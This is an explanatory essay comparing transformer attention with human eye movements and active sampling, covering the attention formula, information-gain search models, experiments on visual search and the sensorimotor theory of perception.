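# Transformer attention compared with eye movements and other active sampling

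## Transformer attention, eye movements and the claimed likeness

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences of tokens, which are pieces of text or image. Today's large language models are transformers. Their central operation is attention, which combines information from different tokens in proportions calculated separately for each token. Psychologists use the same word to mean processing some of the available information at the expense of the rest. In people, the most visible form of this selection is eye movement. The eyes see fine detail in only a small part of a scene, so they jump from place to place. Some authors have likened transformer attention to these jumps, and others have rejected the comparison. Both sides use words such as "attention" and "context" loosely.

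### How a transformer generates text

A language model first splits text into tokens. Most are fragments of words, and *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as examples. A common short word such as "is" often has its own token. The model looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in a table that covers its whole vocabulary and, in the original design, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without information about position, the network would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The model's context is the sequence of tokens it has received or written so far.

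The network then multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as representing the information a token needs, the key as what a token has to offer, and the value as the content it contributes. This description is useful, but it already borrows the language of searching. The network actually matches a query with a key by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products.

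Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the formula that it still uses. For a query $q$ at position $t$, and the keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ of the tokens up to that position, the output $o$ is

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l \le t} e^{s_l}}, \qquad o = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_j v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The first expression gives each token a score. The second, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The third takes the weighted average of the values. One unit that performs this calculation with its own three matrices is an attention head.

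Suppose that the context holds three tokens and that their scaled scores for the current query are 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Real values are vectors, but suppose for simplicity that the tokens' values are the single numbers 10, 0 and 4. The head's output is then about 7.6, of which 6.65 comes from the first token and 0.98 from the third. Another query with scores of 0, 2 and 1 would give an output of about 1.9 from the same three tokens, because the query changes the weights but not the values.

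Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes the head less selective. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of length 64, so they divided by 8, and the scores in the example would have been 16, 0 and 8 before scaling. A softmax over those numbers puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the first token. They suspected that such extreme weights make the network hard to train, because small adjustments then have almost no effect. Attention in this form is "soft" because every permitted token gets some weight.

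A mask determines which tokens a query can draw on. In a text-generating transformer, these are the query's own token and earlier ones. The network sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. If the third token in the example came after the query's position, the first two would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the head's output would be 8.8. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that this restriction makes it possible to generate text one token at a time, since the output at each position does not depend on later tokens.

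A transformer has many stacked layers, each running many attention heads in parallel. The 2017 model, a translation system, had eight heads per attention step and six layers in each of its two halves, one for the source sentence and one for the output. Current models are far larger. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, lists Meta's Llama-3.1-405B with 126 layers and 128 query heads in each, so the model computes more than 16,000 separate weightings of the context for each new token. This differs from a pair of eyes, which points at one place at a time.

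Between attention steps, a smaller network transforms each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information from one token to another. From the second layer upwards, the queries are computed from vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens. Which tokens a head attends to in layer 40 can therefore depend on what the heads in layer 39 retrieved, which is a little like one glance guiding the next. But this all happens in one forward pass, a single run through all the layers, and no new token arrives until it ends.

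New tokens enter the context between forward passes. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass. At the last position, it converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model uses those probabilities to select one token, appends it to the context, and starts the next pass. After a few hundred rounds, much of the context may be text that the model wrote.

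The keys and values of earlier tokens stay valid as the text grows, because the mask prevents them from depending on later tokens. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them in every round. In each round it computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token only, adds the key and value to the cache, and matches the query against the cached keys. Singh describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". For Llama-3-70B, it takes up about 0.33 megabytes of memory per token, or 42 gigabytes for a context of 128,000 tokens. Some systems save space by discarding entries. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the usual scheme, which scores tokens for importance and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Discarding entries leaves less for later queries to read, and neither discarding nor reading adds anything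 new to the cache.

### How eyes sample a scene

Human vision is sharp only at the fovea, a small area of the retina. To see other parts of a scene in detail, people have to move their eyes, which they do several times a second in fast jumps called saccades. The eyes take in most visual detail during fixations, the pauses between saccades.

Where the eyes land depends on both the scene and the person. Vaishnav's doctoral thesis, *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (Toulouse, 2023), separates bottom-up influences, such as a bright colour or a sudden movement, from top-down ones, such as a goal. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration of top-down influence, in which the psychologist Alfred Yarbus found that people's eyes took different paths over the same painting when they had different tasks.

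Reading works this way too, and it is the human activity closest to what a language model does with text. *FBS* (2026), which proposes a transformer modelled on human reading, summarises psychological findings that readers pick up some information about the next word before they fixate it, and that they adjust the length of their fixations and the targets of their saccades to the difficulty of the text. Each saccade changes which words fall on the fovea, while the words on the page stay the same.

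People can also select without moving their eyes, for example by staring at the centre of a screen while concentrating on the corner where a signal is likely to appear. Psychologists call this covert attention, and call selection by eye movement overt attention. The Gradient's *Attention in the Human Brain and Its Applications in ML*, a 2021 explainer by the machine-learning researcher Ekrem Aksoy, describes covert attention as the brain giving some of the information it perceives more weight than the rest, which is close to a description of softmax.

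Overt and covert attention work together. According to *A probabilistic tour of visual attention and gaze shift computational models* (2016), attention has to reach the target of a gaze shift before the eyes do. Researchers disagree about how closely the two are connected. The premotor theory holds that attention and the control of the senses have the same origin, while the classical view treats attention as a separate control system. For the comparison with transformers, the difference between overt and covert shifts matters more than their connection. A saccade changes the image on the retina, so the eye receives detail it was not receiving before, while a covert shift changes what the brain does with light that is already arriving.

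### The likeness and the denial

Robinson and Lawrence (2025), in *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs*, argue for the likeness at length. They start from the illusion that people see a whole scene in detail, although their eyes resolve only a small part of it at any moment. Language models similarly produce fluent answers that suggest a grasp of some wider context. Robinson and Lawrence hold that both systems fill in missing information, which appears as visual illusions in people and as hallucinations (confident false statements) in language models. They conclude that people build up a picture of the world through saccades in fundamentally the same way as language models build up an information context through tokens. Their argument draws on a tradition in vision research that treats the world as an outside memory that the eyes consult when needed.

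The role of attention is less clear. Robinson and Lawrence note that each saccade depends statistically on the ones before it, and suggest that this "could be a key connection" to the way attention relates a token to its neighbours. This is weak support, because processes that involve no looking, such as the weather, also depend statistically on their earlier states.

Their more concrete idea is a "saccade map". Vision researchers record where people fixate on an image, such as a photograph of a face, to learn which parts they rely on. Robinson and Lawrence ask whether researchers could draw a similar map of the abstract space of concepts behind a model's answers, partly by studying where attention falls. Such a map might expose misleading information, show where a user should supply more, or suggest cheaper ways to train models. They pose this as a research question and do not build a map.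 A successful map would not show that attention resembles eye movements, because a record of which tokens received weight could be useful for auditing a model either way.

A larger difficulty is that the viewer changes during the argument. In the saccade map, the model is the viewer, and its attention corresponds to eye movements. When Robinson and Lawrence discuss exploration, the person is the viewer and the model is the scene. They ask whether users pursue a task or respond to whatever the model provides. They also observe that eyes make many small jumps and an occasional large one, and suggest that the same pattern might suit someone exploring a subject by conversation. Elsewhere the model plays the part of the eye, because it comes between a person and far more information than that person could absorb.

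These are separate claims, and the one about conversation is by far the easiest to defend. A user's question determines which answer comes next, and the user can choose the question for that reason. But the user is making that choice, so it doesn't support the claim that the heads inside the model do anything similar. Readers who confuse the two claims will overestimate the likeness.

Robinson and Lawrence raise two doubts of their own. The first is about bandwidth. They put the ratio between the rate at which machines communicate with each other and the rate at which people do at roughly 300 million. For the eye, they take a visual field 120 degrees across and a resolution of 60 pixels per degree, which gives a disc with a radius of 3,600 pixels and an area of about 41 million. At 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second, that comes to around 30,000 megabits per second. The optic nerve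 carries about 10, so the eye has to compress by a factor of 3,000. The gap between model and person is 100,000 times wider, and methods that serve the eye may be useless there. (The 30,000 megabits assume foveal sharpness across the entire field, which no eye has at any one moment, so the figure describes what is there for the eyes to find.)

The other doubt concerns dimensionality. A visual scene has three spatial dimensions, changes over time and obeys the laws of reflected light. A language model's information landscape probably has many more dimensions, and a "jump" from one place to another may mean little in it. Robinson and Lawrence accept that both differences are relevant and reply that experiments will show whether the metaphor is useful. That is a fair answer for a metaphor meant to inspire interface research, but the two doubts are an incomplete test of the likeness itself. The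 bandwidth calculation concerns the channel between a model and its user, so it has no bearing on attention heads. Neither doubt addresses the plainest difference, that a saccade brings in new light while a query reads what the cache already holds.

Engineers who build image-recognition systems also make the comparison, usually in passing. *Saccade Attention Networks* (2026) calls human saccades "a form of sparse attention", meaning attention that reads only a chosen subset of tokens. The system uses the attention pattern of a large trained network to reduce an image to its key features before a smaller network processes them. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) explores a related design, in which one pass over the image produces an attention map, which determines a series of fixations. In both designs, attention selects the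 locations, and a separate step then changes what a network receives. This resembles the way covert attention shifts to a location before the eyes move there, with the separate step corresponding to the saccade, if anything in these systems does.

Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) make a more cautious claim in *From Text to Life*, a survey of what language models have in common with artificial life, the study of lifelike systems in software and hardware. They write that attention "loosely echoes some form of sensorimotor coupling", the two-way dependence between what an animal does and what it senses. Their reason is that attention focuses on parts of the model's sensory input and adjusts the focus through feedback, but they do not specify the feedback. The attention formula contains none, since it goes from scores to weights to an output with no return path. Text generation does involve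 feedback, because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, but a text generator without attention would have this feedback too. Nisioti and colleagues leave open how far "purely textual sensorimotor contingencies" (lawful relations between action and resulting input, here in text alone) would limit a language model compared with other forms of cognition.

Vaishnav takes the opposite position, writing in a thesis that attention in transformers "does not drive active perception", whereas human attention guides both perception and the pursuit of goals. This is one of several contrasts that Vaishnav lists without arguing for them separately. The others are that transformer heads work independently of one another, that their representations are static, and that they deal only with the present configuration, while past states shape human attention. The last contrast needs qualifying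 for text generators, whose cache preserves much of the past. A page earlier, Vaishnav compares the same mechanism favourably with the "central executive" that some psychologists hold responsible for directing human attention. Vaishnav therefore accepts that a transformer may select information according to the task, and denies only that this selection gathers new input.

Vaishnav also built a model that comes closer to active looking. It encodes an image once, then a controller generates a new query at each of four steps, based on what it has read so far, and stores the results in a memory. Vaishnav tested it on 23 puzzles that require working out the rule that divides pictures of abstract shapes into two groups. With 1,000 training examples per puzzle, the model did 11.1% better than a version with transformer-style self-attention on puzzles about whether shapes are the same, and 4.5% better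 on puzzles about their spatial arrangement. So a sequence of queries, each depending on the last, can help even when the input never changes. This is still not eye movement, and Vaishnav lists the restriction to covert attention among the model's limitations.

The disagreement is over which of a transformer's operations, if any, can change what it observes next, as a saccade does for an animal. An attention query only draws on keys and values that are already in place. A generated token is added to the context, but it comes from the model itself, so it is unclear what new information it could provide. A tool call is a piece of text that makes outside software run and add its result to the context, so the context gains something the model did not write.

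## What makes looking an act of sampling

A viewer who makes a saccade chooses which detail to take in next. Researchers call this active sampling, or active sensing: the observer picks an action because of the observation it will bring. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Attention and its Intimate Links to Spatial Cognition*, quote a definition by the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy and others, on which an active perceiver knows why it wishes to sense, chooses what to perceive, and determines how, when and where to do so. "Knows why" is hard to establish for an animal, let alone a machine. Four conditions that an outsider can check do most of the same work:

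1. The observer has limited access and cannot take in everything at once.
2. It chooses among several actions.
3. The choice determines which observation arrives.
4. The observer could not have computed that observation from what it already holds.

Each of these everyday cases fails one condition. A passenger staring straight ahead through a train window keeps seeing new things but doesn't choose any of them, so the second condition fails. Someone pressing buttons on a remote control with a dead battery makes choices and sees new pictures, but the same pictures would have appeared anyway. Someone who turns to a page they know by heart learns nothing new from it, so the fourth condition fails.

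For the first condition, Tsotsos and colleagues ran a pilot experiment in which eight people judged whether two wooden block figures were the same. They were right 37.8% of the time with one printed view of each figure, and 80.89% of the time when they could walk around the real objects, taking an average of 25 views and walking 19.4 metres. The size of this gap is unreliable, because 37.8% is oddly below the 50% or so expected from guessing, and a printed picture also lacks the depth cues of a real object. It makes sense that walking around helped, since the part that distinguishes a figure can be hidden from one viewpoint, and the viewer then has to move to see it.

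### How much a look is worth

The usual measure of an observation's value is information gain, the expected drop in the observer's uncertainty. The best action on this measure is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \Big[\, H(S \mid D) - \sum_o p(o \mid a, D)\, H(S \mid D, a, o) \Big]$$

Here $S$ is the unknown fact, such as where a target is, and $D$ is everything observed so far. A candidate action is $a$, and $o$ is an observation it might produce, with probability $p(o \mid a, D)$. $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits: $H(S \mid D) = -\sum_s p(s \mid D) \log_2 p(s \mid D)$, where $s$ runs over the possible answers. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty now, and the second is the average uncertainty after the action. The arg max, $a^*$, is the action for which the difference is largest.

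Daucé (2017), in *Toward Predictive Machine Learning for Active Vision*, writes the rule as minimising only the second term. This is equivalent because the first term, the current uncertainty, does not depend on what the observer does next. Daucé also points out that the observer receives the observation only after moving, so it has to choose its movement based on a prediction.

Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of four places. The uncertainty is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A perfect look at one place finds the target a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. The rest of the time, three equally likely places remain, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.75 \times 1.58 = 1.19$ bits, so the look gains 0.81 bits on average.

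Now suppose the look is right only 90% of the time, whether or not the target is there. The observer sees a "yes" with probability $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. After a "yes", the chance that the target is in that place rises to 75%, and 1.21 bits of uncertainty remain. After a "no", it falls to 3.6%, and 1.75 bits remain. On average, 1.59 bits remain, so the observer gains 0.41 bits, about half as much as from the perfect look.

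An exact replay of an observation gains nothing if the observer has already used the observation fully. The replay has only one possible outcome, which is already part of $D$, so the uncertainty stays the same. A fresh look at the same place can add information because it can correct an error in the first look. After a "no", a second look at the same place gains 0.08 bits, while a look at one of the other three gains 0.47, so the observer should move on. After a "yes", checking the same place again gains more than looking elsewhere (0.41 bits compared with 0.18).

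Yang, Lengyel and Wolpert (2016), in *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, compute the gain differently. They take the uncertainty about what the observer will see and subtract the part that would remain if the observer already knew the answer. For the 90% look, this again gives $0.88 - 0.47 = 0.41$ bits. The subtraction removes uncertainty that is due only to noise. A screen of random static satisfies the fourth condition because it is impossible to predict, but looking at it gives no information about where the target is.

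### Task and gaze

Yarbus showed in a classic experiment that a viewer's task affects gaze. He fixed a suction cap with a small mirror to the viewer's eye, so that a reflected beam of light traced the eye's path on photosensitive paper. *Yarbus, eye movements, and vision* (Tatler, Wade and colleagues, 2010) recounts how one person looked at Ilya Repin's painting *The Unexpected Visitor* seven times, for three minutes each. The viewer had no instructions the first time. Before the other viewings, Yarbus asked the viewer, for example, to give the people's ages, to remember their clothes, or to estimate how long the visitor had been away. Yarbus explained that the eye's path differed because "different items of information are usually localized in different parts of an object".

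The famous figure comes from a single viewer, but a much larger replication supports it. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, recorded 144 people performing the same seven tasks, with no time limit. Viewers almost ignored the furniture when they judged ages, and spent more than half of their time looking at the visitor when they estimated how long he had been away. A statistical classifier identified the task with 51.7% accuracy from the share of time a person spent on each of seven regions, compared with about 14% for guessing. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity with the painting may account for some of the differences, but it would not explain why viewers looked so much at the visitor for the one question about him.

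A patient with brain damage shows what looking is like when the question does not guide it. Luria, Karpov and Yarbuss (1966), in *Disturbances of active visual perception with lesions of the frontal lobes* (the journal's spelling of Yarbus), showed Repin's painting to a 54-year-old railway worker with a tumour in the right frontal lobe. He could fixate a point and follow a moving spot, although his eyes moved irregularly when he was told to look quickly left and right. Whatever they asked about the painting, his gaze wandered around one region of it. He also jumped to conclusions from single details. When shown a picture of a man who had fallen through ice, he saw a sign reading "Caution" and said there was an infection. In a dark room, with a lantern that lit a spot one centimetre across, he traced the edges of a picture instead of searching it. His eyes and hand still brought in new detail,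 but he no longer chose the movements to suit the question.

### The ideal searcher

Yarbus's work shows that the task affects gaze, but not that people choose their fixations well. To test whether they do, Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, calculated how a perfect searcher with human eyes would behave. The target was a small striped patch at one of 85 places in a disc of visual noise 15 degrees across. They first measured how well people could detect the patch at various distances from the fovea, in flashes about as long as a fixation, and then used these measurements in the simulated searcher.

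After each fixation, it updates the probability that the target is in each of the 85 places, giving more weight to evidence from places it could see well. If one probability is high enough, it stops and reports that place. Otherwise it considers every possible next fixation $k$ and chooses

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{85} p_i \; P(\text{correct} \mid i, k)$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability that the target is at place $i$, and $P(\text{correct} \mid i, k)$ is the chance of then naming the right place if the target is at $i$ and the eye goes to $k$. This rule maximises accuracy after one more look, which is related to information gain but not identical. In the four-place example, a perfect look raises the chance of naming the right place from 25% to 50%, and a 90% look raises it to 45%.

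The simulated searcher often looks at the most likely place, but it sometimes looks between several likely places to see them all at once. It tends not to return to where it has just looked because, as in the example, a "no" makes that place a poor choice for the next look. Occasionally it makes a long jump to an unlikely region to rule it out.

People needed almost as few fixations as the ideal searcher in all twelve combinations of noise and target visibility. They did far better than a simulated searcher that used information perfectly but looked at random, even when that searcher never looked at the same place twice. Their most common saccade length was about 3 degrees, like the ideal searcher's, compared with 7 degrees for the random searcher. The two main observers had the same initials as the authors, J.N. and W.G., but a third observer who did not know the purpose of the study performed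 similarly.

It is less clear what people are computing. A searcher that always fixates the most likely target location needed only half a fixation to two fixations more than the ideal searcher, so the number of fixations barely distinguishes looking for the target from looking for information. Fixation locations distinguish the two strategies better, because people and the ideal searcher both produce a ring of fixations about 5 degrees from the centre, which the other searcher does not. *Eye movement statistics in humans are consistent with an optimal search strategy* (Najemnik and Geisler, 2008) examines the same contrast. Good search also needs little memory. The probability at the target's location rises steeply only in the last fixation or two, so a rough record of where one has already looked is nearly enough.

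Yang and colleagues object that a simple habit could produce matching totals and saccade lengths, so they measured the value of each fixation. Participants decided whether a pattern was patchy or striped. A black mask covered the image, and each fixation uncovered a small spot. No single spot gives the answer, so the best next fixation depends on everything seen so far. To gain the same information, random looking needed 2.93 times as many spots as the participants did, and three simulated habits that copied some of the statistics of their eye movements needed 1.81 to 1.92 times as many. The participants needed 1.45 times as many spots as a searcher that chose ideally but had the same visual noise, biases and inaccurate saccades. Yang and colleagues conclude that people's choice of where to look is about 70% efficient. The main experiment had only three participants, though each made many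 fixations.

Their experiment is also relevant to replays. After the last spot appeared, participants could look over all the uncovered spots again before answering. They averaged 66% correct, while another group whose screen went blank averaged 63%. Well-chosen new spots helped much more than looking at old ones again.

### The price of looking

Neither rule so far puts a price on a look. Eye movements take time and effort, and at some point a searcher has to stop and answer. Ahmad and Yu (2013), in *Active Sensing as Bayes-Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, therefore proposed a controller that minimises the expected value of

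$$\text{cost} = c\,\tau + c_s\,n + e$$

where $\tau$ is the time spent, $n$ is the number of switches from one place to another, and $c$ and $c_s$ are the prices of each. The last term, $e$, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. After every observation, the controller compares the expected cost of stopping with that of looking again, at the same place or elsewhere.

Ahmad and Yu simulated a search with three possible places. When switching between places carried no penalty, a controller that maximised information (Infomax) behaved almost identically to their cost-sensitive controller. When switching was penalised, the cost-sensitive controller switched much less often for similar accuracy, while Infomax behaved as before. The one-step accuracy rule from Najemnik and Geisler often rated several places equally, and it did so badly as a result that Ahmad and Yu left it out of the comparison.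 Such ties can occur when the searcher is already confident. If it gives one place a 97% chance, a single look that is right 90% of the time cannot change its best guess, so the rule rates all the places equally even though a look would still provide information.

In *Cost-sensitive Bayesian control policy in human active sensing*, Ahmad, Huang and Yu (2014) then tested eleven people. The target was one of three patches of moving dots, each visible only while the person looked at it. In most blocks, the odds of the target being in each of the three places were 1:3:9. Participants lost 12.5 points per second and 25 per switch, and they gained 50 for a correct answer or lost 50 for a wrong one. At the most likely place, they were quicker to confirm the target when it was there and slower to reject the patch when it was not. The cost-sensitive model reproduced this pattern and Infomax did not.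 This is good evidence that people take a penalty for switching into account when there is one, but weaker evidence about ordinary looking, which has no point penalties. The researchers had also tuned their own model's settings to fit the data.

### Where people depart from the ideal

Other experiments have found much worse choices of where to look. In *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, Morvan and Maloney (2012) had observers search among three items. The best strategy changed abruptly when the items' spacing or size passed a critical value, but none of the observers changed strategy. Yang and colleagues speculate that their own participants did better because the task was more natural.

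Some of the shortfall may come from limits that the ideal model leaves out. According to *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* (2021), people seem to make fewer long saccades than optimal models do. Those models assume unlimited memory and free movement, whereas long saccades are less accurate in real eyes. *Inefficient Eye Movements* (2019) gives a more radical account, in which a simpler model draws each eye movement at random from a stock of typical saccades. This avoids the heavy computation of working out the gain from every possible fixation two or three times a second. Unlike this model, the random searcher that people easily beat picked places without regard to how eyes usually move.

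In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) found that simple fixed rules can come close to the optimum even when people search within a single fixation, so near-ideal results don't prove that the brain performs the ideal calculation. The four conditions don't require an optimal choice. If a viewer picks saccades by habit, the second condition holds only in a weak form, because the habit may be useful without the viewer predicting what each look will bring, but the choice still determines which part of the scene reaches the fovea.

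### What it means for the environment to respond

People often say that looking is active because the world responds to it. "Responds" can mean that the world changes by itself, that the act changes the world, or that the act changes only what reaches the observer. These come apart in ordinary cases:

| Case | The world changes by itself | The act changes the world | The act changes what reaches the observer |
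|---|---|---|---|
| Looking around a photograph | No | No | Yes |
| Following a moving animal with the eyes | Yes | Not unless the animal notices | Yes |
| Squeezing a sponge | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bat calling in the dark | If its prey moves | Hardly | Yes |

The photograph shows that sampling needs only the last of these. It does not change on its own or because someone looks at it, yet each saccade brings different detail to the fovea, which the viewer could not have worked out beforehand. Repin's painting and the noise in Najemnik and Geisler's displays did not change in response to being looked at either. Models of eye movements include this as an assumption. Daucé assumes that moving the sensor does not affect what the scene contains, and Ahmad and colleagues assume the same of the target's location. In both models, the action changes the observer's beliefs through the observation it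 brings.

A moving animal provides new information without any action by the observer. A camera bolted to a tree would record the movement too, but it isn't sampling in the sense used here because it makes no choice. Movement does affect how much information a look gains. In the four-place example, a second perfect look at an empty place gains nothing if the target has stayed put. If the target jumps to a random place between looks, the second look gains 0.81 bits again.

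The hand has to change the sponge to learn how soft it is, by compressing it and feeling the resistance. Tsotsos and colleagues quote a 1971 remark by Barrow and Popplestone, early researchers in machine vision, that a system can learn about an object by walking round it or, more rewardingly, by prodding it. Prodding can reveal things that can't be seen from any viewpoint, so an observer that can change the world has more observations to choose from. But an act that changes the world isn't sampling if the actor observes nothing as a result, as when someone flips a switch for a lamp in a distant room and never finds out whether it came on.

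A bat's call is closer to the lantern that Luria's patient held, because the bat supplies the energy that it then senses. The call adds sound to the air but normally leaves the cave wall or the insect unchanged. Some moths hear the call and dive, and then the call changes the world as well. The bat learns from the returning echo, whose timing depends on how far away things are. The bat chooses when and where to call, but its surroundings determine what comes back.

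## The sensorimotor theory of perception and its evidence

The link between a bat's call and its echo is an example of a sensorimotor contingency, a lawful relation between what a perceiver does and how its input changes as a result. Some researchers hold that perceiving depends on knowing such relations. The best-known statement of this view is O'Regan and Noë's *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). O'Regan is a psychologist who first studied eye movements in reading, and Noë is a philosopher. The journal printed their article with many critical commentaries and their reply.

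### The hand and the bottle

The main inspiration for the theory came from Donald MacKay, who in the 1960s compared the eye to an exploring hand. A blind person who has held a bottle for some time may get very little sensation from the hand, because the skin adapts, yet still feels a whole bottle. MacKay's explanation is that the brain is ready for the sensations that movement would bring. If the hand slid a little, it would feel smooth glass. Further up it would close around a narrower neck, and further down it would meet the rough edge of a paper label. Similarly, someone looking at a bottle knows that moving their eyes up would bring the neck to the fovea, and moving them down would bring the label there.

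In *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*, O'Regan (1992) argued that if a glance can retrieve any detail, the brain does not need to store a detailed copy of the scene, and the world can serve as an outside memory. The whole scene seems present because every part the viewer checks turns out to be there, much as a refrigerator light seems always on because it is on whenever someone opens the door. O'Regan called this feeling of richness a kind of illusion. O'Regan and Noë later argued that most people are under no illusion, because they correctly take the detail to be in the world rather than in their heads.

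They also note a difference between the outside memory and ordinary memory. A sudden movement in a scene automatically attracts the eyes, so people usually find out when something in view changes, whereas nothing alerts a person who forgets a Latin noun overnight.

### What makes vision different from touch

Nerve signals from the eye are much like those from the ear or the skin, and O'Regan and Noë see nothing in the signals themselves that could make one visual and another tactile. They attribute the difference to the contingencies. The image on the retina shifts and distorts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward, and disappears during a blink. Blinking doesn't affect a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between its arrival at one ear and at the other. A hand can enclose an object and feel its front and back at once, while the eye sees it from one side and at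 a distance, in light that may change.

Some of these laws come from the sense organ and others from the object. A round coin projects an ellipse when it tilts, which astonished one patient who was born blind and later gained sight. On this account, to see that the coin is round is to know how its outline would change with movement. People can also feel that the coin is round, but touch involves different laws.

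Some of these laws hold however the brain encodes its input. When the eye moves along a straight line that extends beyond the field of view, the image of the line stays the same, because one stretch of the line is just like the next. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes a simple mathematical version of the theory in which a vector $s$ represents the current sensory input and a matrix $A$ represents an action, so that the input after the action is $As$. For a movement along the line, $As = s$. Now suppose that something scrambles the optic nerve, which amounts to multiplying every input by a fixed invertible matrix $P$. The line now produces the input $Ps$, and the same eye movement acts on scrambled inputs as $PAP^{-1}$. But

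$$(PAP^{-1})(Ps) = PAs = Ps$$

so the movement still leaves the input unchanged. A perceiver could detect straightness in this way without ever unscrambling the signal. The model is a simplification, since it assumes that only the perceiver's actions change the input, and real senses are not linear.

O'Regan and Noë argue that perception requires both lawful input and a perceiver "tuned" to the laws, and they illustrate this with a guided missile. If the missile turns left, the target shifts to the right in its camera image, and a working guidance system takes this into account. A faulty system may receive the same images but fail to use them. In people, mastery of the laws is practical know-how, like the ability to ride a bicycle, and few could describe the laws involved.

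In the sensorimotor theory, a person becomes aware of a feature by using it in thought, speech or planning. A driver absorbed in conversation can adjust to the car ahead without noticing that it is red, because the driver is not using the colour in any of these ways.

### How much movement is supposed to matter

"Perception depends on action" can mean at least three things, in rising order of strength:

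- The helping claim: movement improves perception.
- The learning claim: a perceiver must acquire perceptual skill through its own movement.
- The constitutive claim: perceiving consists in exercising knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies.

Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, divide views of perceptual learning by whether activity only helps learning, is causally necessary for it, or is part of the learning itself. Hardly anyone disputes that activity helps. Tsotsos and colleagues found that people who could walk around block figures judged them far better than people who had one printed view. The third view is what distinguishes the sensorimotor theory. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, describes it as the view that all perception is like touch, and that what people perceive depends on what they do, know how to do, or are ready to do.

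Evidence for the learning claim does not establish the constitutive claim. Most people learn to read from a teacher, for example, but reading doesn't consist in being taught. The constitutive claim could also be true without the learning claim, if an animal were born knowing how its movements affect its input.

### Change blindness

In a typical change blindness experiment, people look at a picture of a natural scene in which a large object repeatedly moves, changes colour or disappears. The change would normally draw their attention, so the experimenters prevent this by making the whole screen flicker at that moment, by making the change during a saccade or a blink, or by splashing a few distracting blobs over the picture. People then find the change very hard to spot, although it is obvious once they know what it is. Eye tracking has shown that they sometimes miss it while looking straight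 at it.

Other results support the same conclusion. In a flight simulator that projected flight information onto the windscreen, two of eight experienced airline pilots landed through a large jet standing on the runway. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and others, people searched the same unchanging display for a series of different targets, up to 350 times, and got no faster. They were faster when they had memorised the items and searched without a display, yet when the display was there, they seem to have searched it again each time instead of relying on memory.

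This is good evidence for something like an outside memory, but O'Regan and Noë say that change blindness vindicates their whole framework. The psychologists Brian Scholl and Daniel Simons disagree in a commentary on the article. Viewers might store both versions of a picture and never compare them, so failing to notice a change doesn't prove that they stored nothing. Even if the world serves as an outside memory, knowledge of contingencies might play no part in seeing. O'Regan and Noë reply that other explanations are possible but that theirs also covers many other findings and predicted change blindness, which doesn't answer the logical objection. Change blindness gives no direct support to any of the three claims about movement.

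### Images that move with the eye

An optical device can make an image follow the eye so that it always falls on the same part of the retina. The image then loses contrast, breaks up or fades to grey. The retina responds weakly to anything constant, and O'Regan and Noë accept that this explains part of the fading. To that extent, vision needs changing input, which a flickering image might provide as well as a moving eye does. The fading therefore supports at most the claim that exploration helps us see, rather than the stronger claim that seeing requires it.

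An experiment by Tatjana Nazir and O'Regan is more informative about learning. People had to distinguish three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, and each symbol vanished as soon as their eyes moved. They needed hundreds of trials, and even then they often failed to recognise a symbol that appeared half a degree away from where they had learned it. So people can learn to see a shape without moving their eyes, which counts against the strictest version of the learning claim, but the learning is slow and transfers poorly.

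### Inverting goggles and prisms

Goggles that turn the image upside down or swap left and right change the contingencies all at once. Wearers are helpless at first, can get around after a few days, and find their new visual world normal after about two weeks. They adapt to some changes sooner than others. In a 1951 study by Ivo Kohler, one wearer saw the traffic on the correct side of the road after 18 days, but the number plates still looked like mirror writing. Another man, in a study by J. G. Taylor, practised by walking around a chair and touching it with his body. On the eighth day he saw the chair on both sides of him at once, and the one on the correct side looked ghostly.

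If seeing meant inspecting a single internal picture, correcting it should have corrected the traffic and the number plates together. O'Regan and Noë explain the difference by treating reading and judging left from right as separate skills with separate contingencies. The uneven adaptation supports the learning claim, but it might also occur in a brain with several internal maps for different tasks.

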